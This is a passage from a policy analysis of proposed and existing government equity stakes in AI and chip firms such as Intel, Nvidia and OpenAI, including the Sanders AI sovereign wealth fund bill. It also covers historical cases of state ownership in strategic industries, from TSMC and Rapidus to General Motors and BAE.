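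Preliminary agreements also make the deals harder to count. The government announced the xLight deal in December 2025 and completed it in June 2026, so a count made in March could reasonably include it or leave it out. Most of the quantum deals had not closed when the Journal counted them.

The totals vary even more, from about $10 billion to about $30 billion. Intel's $8.9 billion and the $400 million for MP Materials already come to $9.3 billion, so a total near $10 billion probably leaves out most of the deals that have only been announced. The Council on Foreign Relations' figure of around $30 billion evidently includes far more of them. Totals can also differ depending on whether they include loans and partners' money. The $2.15 billion investment in Korea Zinc, for example, came from the Defense Department and private investors, and eight of the minerals deals include loans.

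None of these totals measures what the stakes are worth now. Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as spending and provide little way to record a gain, so the rise in the Intel stake's value to $42 billion in July did not appear in any budget document. The government does not list all its holdings in one place. Outsiders can value the Intel stake from the company's filings and share price, but they cannot do the same for xLight, which is private and has neither.

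## What would a government stake in Nvidia or OpenAI involve?

The government does not own a stake in Nvidia, and neither the White House nor OpenAI has announced a government stake in OpenAI. President Trump has said he might like part of Nvidia. OpenAI has reportedly offered 5% of its shares to a public fund and suggested that its rivals do the same. Senator Bernie Sanders, the only one of the three to have published terms, wants the public to own half of every large AI company.

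### Nvidia: an idea without terms

On 23 November 2026, a CNBC presenter asked Trump whether he had considered a government stake in Nvidia. Trump said he "would have loved it" but didn't want a lawsuit over insider trading, according to Mancini's *Trump Says He ‘Would Have Loved’ an Nvidia Stake*. The next day he told the New York Post that he had thought about a stake but not brought it up, and that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. On 1 December, Semafor reported that he had discussed the idea with White House officials, several of whom said it should be taken seriously.

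Trump had still not raised the idea of a stake with Nvidia, and Hindustan Times notes that no details of its size, structure or timing have emerged. When CBS News asked about the Semafor report, the White House pointed to the CNBC interview, in which Trump sounded more doubtful than in his other remark. The evidence that he is serious therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials.

Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) presents Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as an opponent of a federal stake. But his remark that Nvidia didn't need financial support appears to date from August 2025, just after the Intel deal, so it is weak evidence of his current view.

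Trump made these comments just after helping Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, get his job back. Huang had resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that lawmakers are investigating over chip smuggling. US officials allege that she has ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang says he does not believe she was an intelligence asset or that he gave her sensitive information. According to Yeni Şafak, Trump lobbied the board, which voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Jensen Huang after senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no security risk.

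Huang faced hostile questions from both parties at a Senate hearing on 3 December. He said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. He also said he did not think Trump expected anything in return for his help, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). The senators are still investigating and have authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

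The episode shows why Trump might worry about insider trading. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day the board reinstated Huang, and the government's assurances had helped bring that about. If the government had bought 5% of Nvidia at the previous day's closing price, it would have gained roughly $47 billion at the sellers' expense. Export rules raise the same problem, because officials know before anyone else whether Nvidia will be allowed to sell a new chip in China.

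Trump also personally held between $13 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock*. The White House says outside managers make all his investment decisions.

### OpenAI's 5%

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI. In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks with the administration about how this might work. The leading American AI developers would each put 5% of their equity into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth (Ziady, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The people who described the talks said a deal might need an act of Congress.

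OpenAI can offer only its own shares, and its competitors have shown little enthusiasm for offering theirs. Executives at Microsoft and Meta rebuffed the idea of stakes in June, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Huang said then that he had not discussed it with the White House. Anthropic was more open, and its policy framework that month mentioned sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and accounts that would give individuals capital of their own. Mentioning these options does not commit Anthropic to giving up 5% of the company.

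Trump's advisers disagreed about where any shares should go. Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Trump had ordered work on such a fund in February 2025, but officials dropped the broader plan later that year amid concerns about the national debt. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has since described the government's existing stakes as "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", Roytburg reports.

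Some Republicans in Congress are unimpressed by the proposal. Senator Cynthia Lummis called it a "head-scratcher", and Senator John Kennedy said he trusted AI company leaders about as much as he trusted a rest-stop bathroom.

OpenAI may have several reasons to offer the shares. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants public support, friendship with Trump or government contracts. Altman first pitched government stakes in 2025, and his pitch was public by mid-June, so the government's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 can't have been the original reason. The offer might still look like an attempt to placate officials, because the Financial Times reported the 5% proposal less than a week after OpenAI agreed to that request.

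### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in newly issued shares, that would give the Treasury 50% of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their 100 shares, but their stake would fall from all of the company to half.

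The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, including the special class with extra votes that founders often use to keep control. Suppose a founder has 100 shares with ten votes each and outside investors have 900 shares with one vote each. The founder has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%. The Treasury would receive 100 new ten-vote shares and 900 new one-vote shares, reducing the founder to 26% of the votes.

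The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from certain AI businesses, though Sanders's office describes the targets as the largest AI companies. These businesses include running large AI data centres, supplying chips or equipment for them, making advanced robots, and developing or selling models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Nvidia would clearly be covered, as would many lesser-known companies, such as makers of networking and storage equipment.

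Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate the AI part. Google would presumably have to split its models and data centres from its search engine, and Nvidia would have to split off its graphics chips for games. Even a willing company would probably need longer than that to divide its staff, patents and contracts.

The tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares, including to its employees. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion, half of it owned by the Treasury, sells $10 billion of new shares to investors. The company is now worth $1.01 trillion, and the Treasury must still own half, or $505 billion. The new investors hold the $10 billion of shares they paid for, which leaves the earlier private owners with $495 billion, $5 billion less than before. Frontier developers raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, so the rule would give them a strong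 reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The President would choose its members from lists submitted by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for misconduct or similar failings. The commission would vote the shares and place as many directors on each board as those votes allowed. Senator Sanders describes the result in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* as equal representation on the boards.

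The bill has not left committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November's midterm elections, but the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it.

### Four ways to acquire the shares

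A government can buy shares, accept them in place of a subsidy, receive them as a gift or take them as a tax.

| Route | Who bears the cost | Whose ownership shrinks | Votes and vetoes | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Taxpayers | Nobody's, if the government buys existing shares | Ordinary votes, unless the government gives them up; no veto | Congress must provide the money and the authority to hold shares |
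| Conversion of a subsidy | The company's owners, if the subsidy would otherwise have come free | Existing owners' | Set by contract; Intel's shares mostly vote with its board | A subsidy law that allows it, which is in dispute for Intel |
| Donation | The owners who give the shares | Existing owners', if the company issues new shares | Set by contract; none reported for OpenAI | Authority to accept and keep the shares, probably from Congress |
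| Levy in stock | Existing owners | Existing owners', by half under the Sanders bill | Under the bill, half the votes in every class, and board seats | An act of Congress that survives a constitutional challenge |

Buying shares is legally the simplest route if Congress agrees, but a stake in Nvidia would be expensive. At the $3.7 trillion valuation that CBS News gave in late November, 5% would cost $185 billion, about 21 times what the government put into Intel. The entire $39 billion that Congress set aside for CHIPS Act factory grants would buy about 1%.

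Buying at the market price also gives the public no net gain at first, since the shares are worth what taxpayers paid for them. If the Treasury borrowed $185 billion at an illustrative 4%, it would pay $7.4 billion a year in interest. The public would gain only if the shares earned more than that. If the shares fell in value, taxpayers would bear the loss.

The government acquired its Intel stake by converting grants into shares. That would not work for Nvidia, which, as The Business Times points out, has received no equivalent funding. The grants were for companies that make chips in the United States, and Nvidia designs chips for other companies to make.

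Nvidia pays the government, which collects 25% on certain chips bound for China. Officials could in theory give up some of that money in exchange for shares. But Nvidia would then be paying for export permission in shares, which would raise the same legal objections as paying in cash.

American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* notes that the administration has also used the Defense Production Act and converted federal loans to acquire stakes in other companies. If a frontier developer accepted a large federal loan for its data centres, the government might later demand repayment in shares.

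A donated stake costs taxpayers nothing, but existing shareholders pay for it by owning less of the company. If OpenAI created new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, an investor who had owned 10% would own 9.5%. Directors generally need a business reason for giving away something worth $42.6 billion, and an investor might sue, as an Intel shareholder has done. Goodwill in Washington could count as a reason, but it would be awkward to explain in court, because showing that the goodwill was valuable would make the donation look less like a gift.

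Whether a stake counts as a donation or a levy also depends on how free the company is to refuse. Semafor suggests that the June export controls on Anthropic could become a step toward government equity if Trump chose to use threats. Primack argues that Trump has already shown he can bully Nvidia's board. Primack also expects any deal to attract scrutiny in Congress, where both parties are frustrated with Huang and the White House.

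Congress could impose a levy without the companies' consent, but it would have to pass a law. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that the government was taking their property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. Sanders could reply that the levy is a tax, which Congress has the power to impose. However, a tax that takes half of a company and the accompanying votes is unlike most taxes that courts have considered.

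A fund to hold the shares needs legislation too. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says no executive order can create one, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

### Five dollars or a thousand

OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would distribute about $1.7 billion, or $5 for each of 340 million Americans. Sanders's office promises more than $1,000 each in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

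| Stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion (4%) | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2 billion (4%) | $6 |
| 5% of Nvidia at $3.7 trillion | $185 billion | $7.4 billion (4%) | $22 |
| 50% of all companies covered by the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion (5%) | $1,029 |

The $1 trillion figure is roughly what Semafor expected OpenAI to be worth after it listed on the stock market. Each further $100 billion in value would add only 59 cents per person a year, so even a far more valuable OpenAI wouldn't make much difference to a household. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) uses the example of a $3 trillion company, and at that value 5% of OpenAI would pay each American about $18 a year.

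Sanders's dividend is about 205 times OpenAI's. He would take ten times the share of each company and pay out 5% a year instead of 4%. The remaining factor of about 16 comes from including many more companies, whose combined value would be $14 trillion if a half share is worth $7 trillion. If all of those companies gave the 5% stake OpenAI suggests, the fund would hold $700 billion, and a 4% payout would give each person $82 a year.

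The $7 trillion figure is probably too high, because it is based on the companies' valuations before the tax. Investors would presumably pay less for a company once its directors could put other goals ahead of profit and each new issue of shares carried a tax. If the companies lost a third of their value, the dividend would fall to about $690.

Raising the cash is a bigger problem, because many AI companies spend what they earn on expansion. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends "for a very long time". To provide the fund with $350 billion a year through dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same amount per share. Without such dividends, the fund would have to sell shares or the government would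 have to find the money elsewhere.

Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake in each company would fall to about 30% in ten years, reducing its voting power too. A fund would have trouble paying people from shares that produce little cash while keeping its voting power. Congress would also have to approve the spending, so no household would have an automatic right to the $1,000.

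This is less of a problem for Alaska's fund, which started with oil revenue that arrived as cash and invested it in many kinds of companies. A fund that held only AI shares would lose value whenever investors lost confidence in AI, possibly just when people who had lost jobs to AI needed the payments.

DeHaven's more basic objection is that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies belong to their shareholders. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource, because developers trained their models on everyone's books, art, code and conversations. That seems a decent argument for making model developers pay something, but a weaker one for giving the public half of Nvidia, whose chip designs owe much less to that material. A better argument for including Nvidia is that it profits from the models, but electricity companies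 also profit from them, and the bill doesn't take a half stake in those companies.

The bill's findings list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. All three have proposed ways to share the gains, but OpenAI's reported offer is a tenth of what Sanders wants, and the findings quote Musk only on sending people government cheques, which the government could do without owning a stake in any company.

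### Who would get a say over chips and models?

OpenAI's offer is almost entirely about sharing wealth. The reports mention no board seat, veto or access to model weights, and 5% of the votes would rarely decide anything. A stake in Nvidia on the same terms as the government's stake in Intel would make the government one of the company's larger owners, but it would also carry no right to see a chip design or object to a sale. Trump could ask for more, as he did with the golden share in US Steel, but he has not said he wants more.

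The Sanders bill would give the government half of a company's votes, enough to block any proposal that needs a majority. Half would often be enough to pass proposals too, because many private shareholders don't vote. If holders of four-fifths of the private shares voted, the commission would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%. A company that underpaid the tax would owe 60% of its shares instead of 50%, which would give the commission an outright majority.

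The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue these goals even when that cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Preventing foreign access to chip designs and model weights is not one of these goals, although one commissioner would represent public safety or national security interests. The directors could perhaps treat the theft of model weights as a public safety issue and demand better protection. They could also delay the release of a model they thought dangerous.

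Sanders says the public should be able to slow AI down, but another clause might make that harder. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. If its directors at OpenAI and Anthropic both voted to delay their next models, the companies could argue that the votes violated this clause. If only the directors at OpenAI did so, Anthropic would gain customers while OpenAI waited. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, worries instead that the ban would be very hard to enforce when the government's directors at every company have the same goals.

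## What does the record of state ownership in strategic industries show?

Governments buy stakes in strategic companies for different reasons, so how well state ownership has worked depends on what each government wanted. Taiwan wanted to build a chip industry and succeeded. The US Treasury lost more than $10 billion on General Motors, but it had invested to prevent the company's collapse, not to make a profit. Governments have sometimes funded capacity that private investors would not, and their vetoes have helped keep some companies under domestic ownership. There is much less evidence that a government stake protects a company's secrets.

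### Building an industry: TSMC and Rapidus

Taiwan's government founded TSMC in 1987 as a joint venture with the Dutch company Philips to promote the island's chip industry, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd*, a company history. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, puts the start-up funding at $48 million. A state development fund provided 48.3% of it and Philips 27.5%. The rest came from Taiwanese companies that joined under government pressure. Two more rounds in 1988 brought the total to $282 million.

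The state's holding shrank over the years after TSMC listed its shares in 1994. The development fund now owns about 6% and has a seat on the board. TSMC had about 65% of the market for making other companies' chips in 2024, according to Fundamentei's *Taiwan Semiconductor*, an investor profile.

The state's money mattered, because local companies were reluctant to invest and the government had to press them. But TSMC had many other advantages, most of which a government would not reproduce by taking a shareholding alone. It began production in a plant leased from a state research institute, using the institute's manufacturing processes. Philips contributed technology, patents and orders, and installed the first chief executive, according to SemiWiki, a chip industry site. TSMC also made chips only for other companies, which suited designers who couldn't afford factories, and the number of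 such designers soon grew.

TSMC is also famous because it succeeded, and not every state-backed chipmaker has. In 2009 Japan put 30 billion yen of public money into Elpida, a maker of memory chips. Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Micron, an American competitor, bought it the next year.

Japan is trying again with Rapidus, which eight companies founded in 2022 with 7.3 billion yen. Rapidus aims to start mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027 with technical help from IBM, according to Japan Today's *Japanese gov't owns 11% voting rights in Rapidus*. The government bought 100 billion yen of shares in February 2026. Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reports a further 150 billion yen in June.

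The Japanese government normally has 11.5% of the votes in Rapidus. If the chipmaker runs into serious trouble, the government can convert its non-voting shares and raise its votes to about 60%. With support from some private shareholders, it could then reach the two-thirds majority needed to force through a restructuring, according to UDN's *日本政府擴大投資「國家隊」晶片商Rapidus 成最大股東*. A golden share also lets the government veto the choice of directors, share transfers, mergers and alliances, partly to keep out foreign buyers.

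The Rapidus arrangement is sensible for a risky factory project because managers are mostly free to run the company while the plan is working, and the state can take over when its money is most at risk. The US government's warrants in Intel do roughly the opposite, since they lose value as Intel weakens. A lot will depend on who decides that Rapidus is in trouble, and how early.

But the shares are a small part of the public money going to Rapidus. By February the government had paid the company 1.7 trillion yen for research and development, and it planned to pay about 930 billion more over the following two years. Together, these sums are over ten times what it has put into shares. If Rapidus succeeds, the subsidies will deserve much more of the credit than the stake.

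It is too early to judge the result. Rapidus has a pilot line and has produced working 2-nanometre transistors, according to Tom's Hardware, but making them reliably in large numbers is much harder. In February it was talking to more than 60 possible customers but would not name any. It needs over 7 trillion yen in total, far more than the state and private investors have supplied so far.

### China's chip fund and its 1% shares

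China has put state money into chips on a much larger scale. It created the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014 to make the country self-sufficient in chips. The fund has financed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and the memory company YMTC, and its third phase raised $47 billion in 2024, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada* (2026).

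By 2023 SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, although US export controls barred it from buying the most advanced machines. SMIC remains well behind TSMC. The fund's money clearly helped, but so did other subsidies and engineers with foreign experience. The export controls may have helped too, because they left Chinese customers with fewer foreign chips to buy. The fund also had a serious governance problem, and in 2022 Chinese investigators opened corruption cases against several of its senior figures.

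State capital now dominates Chinese technology investment. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data from Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Part of that rise came from Western and private Chinese investors pulling back, so state funding did not necessarily grow by the same proportion. Chen warns of overcapacity, which is a danger when many local governments each want their own champion.

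The Chinese state invested in DeepSeek, one of the country's leading model developers, in June 2026, when the company raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The Information reported that the only exception was the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, with votes and no ban on selling. Reuters cited that report in *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* but could not verify it.

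The fund put in around $150 million, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. A stock-exchange filing implies that the company is worth about $52 billion, according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026), which would make the fund's stake only 0.3%. Liang could outvote the fund on anything. The special terms suggest that he was unwilling or unable to treat the state like other investors. In October more state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

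The DeepSeek holding resembles the "special management shares" that Chinese state investors have taken in internet companies, typically about 1%. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. State investors usually take these stakes to oversee online content. What the stakes add is unclear, because Chinese regulators can already order a platform to remove almost anything, though a director hears about plans earlier than a regulator would. Published reports on DeepSeek mention no board seat or veto for the state's AI fund, so its stake may carry fewer rights than the 1% share in ByteDance's subsidiary.

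### Keeping a company in national hands

Japan bought all of JSR, a leading maker of photoresist, the light-sensitive material that chipmakers use to print circuits. A state-backed fund, Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), paid about 904 billion yen in 2024, according to Jiji Press' *Govt-Backed JIC’s Tender Offer for JSR Successful*. JIC said it wanted to use JSR to combine Japan's many small makers of chip materials. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, thought the deal was also meant to keep JSR's strengths in Japan, because delisting the company would put it out of foreign buyers' reach, according to 古川 (2023), in *革新機構がＪＳＲにＴＯＢ、１株4350円*.

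JSR made no large acquisitions under JIC. Its life-sciences business caused an operating loss of 209 billion yen in the year to March 2025, and its new chief executive said the company was not ready to buy other companies. After it sold some side businesses and demand from AI grew, it made an operating profit of 40.5 billion yen the following year, according to Toyo Keizai's *三井化学がJSRを1.8兆円で買収*.

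On 9 November 2026 JIC agreed to sell JSR to Mitsui Chemicals, another Japanese company. The sale will bring some consolidation, though with JSR as the target rather than the buyer. JSR will also stay Japanese. JIC's ownership was not strictly necessary for that, since Japan can screen foreign takeovers under its investment law. But as the owner, JIC could choose the buyer it thought best for the industry from seven or eight candidates, which a screening office can't do.

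Its choice of Mitsui Chemicals was odd in one respect, because the price of 1.84 trillion yen, including JSR's debts, is nearly three times the buyer's own market value. CNA's *Mitsui Chemicals to buy chip materials firm JSR for $11.6 billion* reports that Mitsui Chemicals will take out a bridge loan of 1.64 trillion yen, and that its shares fell 8.5% on the day. CFIUS opposed Broadcom's purchase of Qualcomm partly because debt on this sort of scale might reduce research spending. JSR's state owner has nonetheless sold it to a heavily indebted buyer, evidently because the buyer was domestic and had a plan for the industry.

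European governments have more often relied on golden shares, which many used to keep a veto over foreign control when they privatised defence and energy companies in the 1980s and 1990s. The British government holds a £1 share in BAE Systems, which makes fighter jets and submarines. The share protects rules that limit any foreign holder to 15% of the votes and require most of the directors to be British. BAE is still British, but the share is only part of the reason. The Ministry of Defence is one of BAE's main customers, and no buyer would want the company against the ministry's wishes. BAE's planned merger with EADS, now Airbus, collapsed in 2012 because the British, French and German governments could not agree on terms.

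The EU's Court of Justice struck down several golden shares outside defence because they restricted the free movement of capital between countries. Two energy cases it decided on 4 June 2002 show what it objected to.

France required a minister's approval before anyone could hold more than 10%, 20% or a third of the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and could also stop the company from selling certain subsidiaries. The European Court of Justice accepted that France could protect its oil supply in a crisis. But it ruled against France because the rules gave no criteria for refusing approval, so investors could not know in advance what would be allowed.

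Belgium held golden shares in two gas companies. Its minister could oppose the sale of pipelines and other strategic assets, but only after the companies had given notice of the sale, within a fixed time and with written reasons that a court could review. The EU's Court of Justice upheld these powers. A veto over moving model weights or selling chip designs would be much easier to defend if it had the same limits, even in a country where EU law does not apply. Different rules apply to defence companies because the EU treaties let governments protect essential security interests in arms production.

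Foreign companies bought into strategic firms after governments gave up their vetoes, which is some evidence that the vetoes had worked. Britain lost a case over its golden share in the airport operator BAA in 2003, and the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA three years later. The evidence from Portugal is less clear. The Court ruled against the state's special rights in the electricity company EDP in 2010, and a Chinese state company agreed to buy 21% of EDP at the end of 2011. But the seller was the Portuguese government itself, which needed money in a debt crisis.

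### The General Motors rescue, and earning a return

GM was close to collapse in late 2008, and banks could not lend to it. The US Treasury provided about $49.5 billion in total and owned 61% of the new company after GM's 2009 bankruptcy. It aimed to save GM and its suppliers, then sell its stake.

The Treasury had almost complete legal control of GM, but it promised to vote only on major matters, such as the choice of directors, and to stay out of daily management. In March 2009, when GM depended on emergency loans and the government did not yet own shares, the Treasury had made the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign as part of the rescue.

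GM returned to profit in 2010 and sold shares to the public that November. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013. It had recovered about $39 billion, which left a loss of about $10.5 billion, or 21% of what it invested. A later write-off raised the loss to about $11.2 billion.

The money almost certainly saved GM in roughly its existing form, since no private lender was offering enough. The shares mattered less than the cash and the bankruptcy, which freed GM from many of its debts. Taking shares let the government put money into a company that could not afford to borrow more, and recover some of it later. That reason does not apply to Nvidia, which can afford to borrow.

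The American news site SAN contrasts the car rescues, in which the government promised to sell its shares once the companies were stable, with the recent stakes, which have no such plan. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes the recent stakes as bids for control. That seems too strong for Intel, where the government has promised to vote with the board on most matters. But she is right to criticize the lack of an exit strategy, because a government that has never said what it wants from a stake can't easily tell when to sell it.

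JSR looks like a better investment than GM. Mitsui is due to pay about 1.39 trillion yen for the shares, 54% more than JIC paid, according to Jiji Press' *Mitsui Chemicals Announces Deal to Acquire JSR*. JIC will not be paid until the deal closes in the second half of fiscal 2027, and the Development Bank of Japan, another state body, is providing about a seventh of the price.

Even then, the state's management would not deserve credit for the whole gain, because the AI boom raised the value of chip suppliers generally. Shares in Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, which also makes photoresist and is not state-owned, tripled in the year to May 2026, according to CNA's *Japan state-backed fund considering sale of chipmaking materials maker JSR, sources say*. A fund that bought shares in several such companies might well have done better, though it could not have chosen JSR's next owner.

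### Protecting secrets

Taiwan's state fund owned shares in TSMC and had a director on its board in August 2025, when prosecutors charged three people with taking trade secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. TSMC's own monitoring had detected the leak and prosecutors brought the case under a national security law, so neither the detection nor the prosecution depended on the state's shares.

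The state's stake in TSMC also did not stop employees from taking know-how elsewhere. Liang Mong-song, one of its senior researchers, left in 2009 and later worked for Samsung. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, which the Big Fund had financed. In his case, state ownership may have helped SMIC more than TSMC.

The Japanese government might use its veto over Rapidus's alliances to block a partnership that would give away too much technology. But there is no public evidence that any government in these cases used its shares to improve security inside a company, for example by limiting who could open design files.

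### What larger samples show

A handful of cases can't show whether state ownership usually helps. Economists have compared large numbers of companies, but the comparison is hard because governments tend to buy into companies that are failing or that seem too important to lose.

Comparing state-backed companies with others can make state ownership look harmful if the government bought into companies that were already failing. Suppose six of ten chipmakers are healthy and earn 8% a year on their assets, while the other four are failing and lose 10%. The government buys into the four and improves their results by five percentage points, so they lose only 5%. The state-backed companies would still do 13 points worse than the others, although the government had helped every one of them. The comparison can just as easily make state ownership look too beneficial if the government bought into companies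 that were already succeeding. State funds invested in DeepSeek after it had become famous, so its later success would be weak evidence of what their money did.

The best-known survey is William Megginson and Jeffry Netter's *From State to Market* (2001), which reviewed dozens of studies of privatisation and state ownership across many countries. They concluded that private companies are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. One study they covered, by Anthony Boardman and Aidan Vining (1989), compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States and adjusted for industry, country and size. It found that companies with mixed state and private ownership did about as badly as fully state-owned ones. But only about two dozen of the 500 had mixed ownership, and many of those were in industries very unlike chip design.

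Newer work is more favorable to small state stakes. Kevin Zheng Zhou, Gerald Yong Gao and Hongxin Zhao (2017), in *State Ownership and Firm Innovation in China*, followed two large groups of Chinese manufacturers over several years. State ownership brought companies more resources for research but made them less efficient at turning those resources into innovation. Companies in which the state held a minority stake had the best results.

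Some invented figures show how that can happen. If a small stake brings 20% more research money but makes each yuan 10% less productive, the company would innovate 8% more (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If a large stake brings 30% more money but makes each yuan 30% less productive, the company would innovate 9% less (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91).

Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio (2013) found something similar in *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder*, a study of listed Brazilian companies between 1995 and 2009. Minority stakes held by the state development bank were associated with higher profitability, and with more investment by companies that had good projects but little access to capital. The benefit was much smaller for companies in large business groups, and it shrank as Brazil's financial markets and other institutions developed. Studies of this kind compare each company with its own past,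 which removes some of the selection problem but not all of it, because a company that the state buys at its lowest point might have recovered anyway.

These results probably apply more to Rapidus than to Nvidia or OpenAI. A small state holding seems to help mostly by providing money that companies could not get elsewhere, and America's largest AI companies have had little trouble raising money.

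An experiment in China avoided the selection problem by studying fund managers' preferences about investors rather than companies' performance. In *Investing with the Government*, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu (2024) showed private-equity and venture-capital fund managers profiles of possible investors, randomly varying details such as government ties. The managers had reason to answer honestly because their answers would affect which real investors they met. On average, privately owned fund managers disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they feared political interference, and this dislike was strongest among the most successful managers.

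If companies can choose whether to take a state shareholder, the strongest may decline, and the government may end up with stakes in those that had few alternatives.

### The cases side by side

| Case | State's stake and rights | Main aim | Result | How much did the stake matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 48.3% at the start, about 6% now; ordinary shares | Build a chip industry | World's largest contract chipmaker | Early money was important, but so were Philips, the state laboratory and the business model |
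| Rapidus | 11.5% of votes, up to about 60% in a crisis; golden share | Build advanced factories at home | Working transistors, no named customers | Less than the subsidies, so far |
| China's Big Fund | Shares in many chip companies | Self-sufficiency | Real progress, still behind TSMC | Substantial, but hard to separate from subsidies and export controls |
| DeepSeek | About 0.3% for the state's AI fund in the first round, with votes | Not published | Too early to tell | Very little by votes; informal influence unknown |
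| JSR | 100% | Combine chip-material makers | Agreed sale to a Japanese buyer, 54% above cost | It let the state choose the buyer; the market explains much of the gain |
| General Motors | 61%, mostly unused votes | Prevent collapse | Company survived; loss of $10.5 billion to $11.2 billion | The cash was decisive, the shares much less so |
| BAE Systems | One £1 share, protecting limits on foreign control | Keep a defence company British | Still British | Useful, alongside the government's power as a customer |

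## Does a government that owns part of an AI firm regulate it better or worse?

A government that buys shares in a chip designer or a frontier developer still has to license the company's exports, test its models and punish its security failures. Owning part of the company could help officials do this work if it gave them information or the power to block decisions that they would otherwise lack. The stakes that Washington has taken or discussed mostly provide neither, but they do give the government a financial reason to be lenient. A small passive stake therefore probably makes regulation a little worse. Running a developer outright could turn out far better or far worse than today's arrangements.

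### What the case for public control depends on

The more detailed proposals for public control of AI go well beyond shareholdings. Belfield wants the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs jointly with companies, at sites with extensive security. He argues that training runs controlled by a technology giant or a single state alone would be less secure, less legitimate and more prone to misuse.

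In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what safety would require in a government-run project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development.

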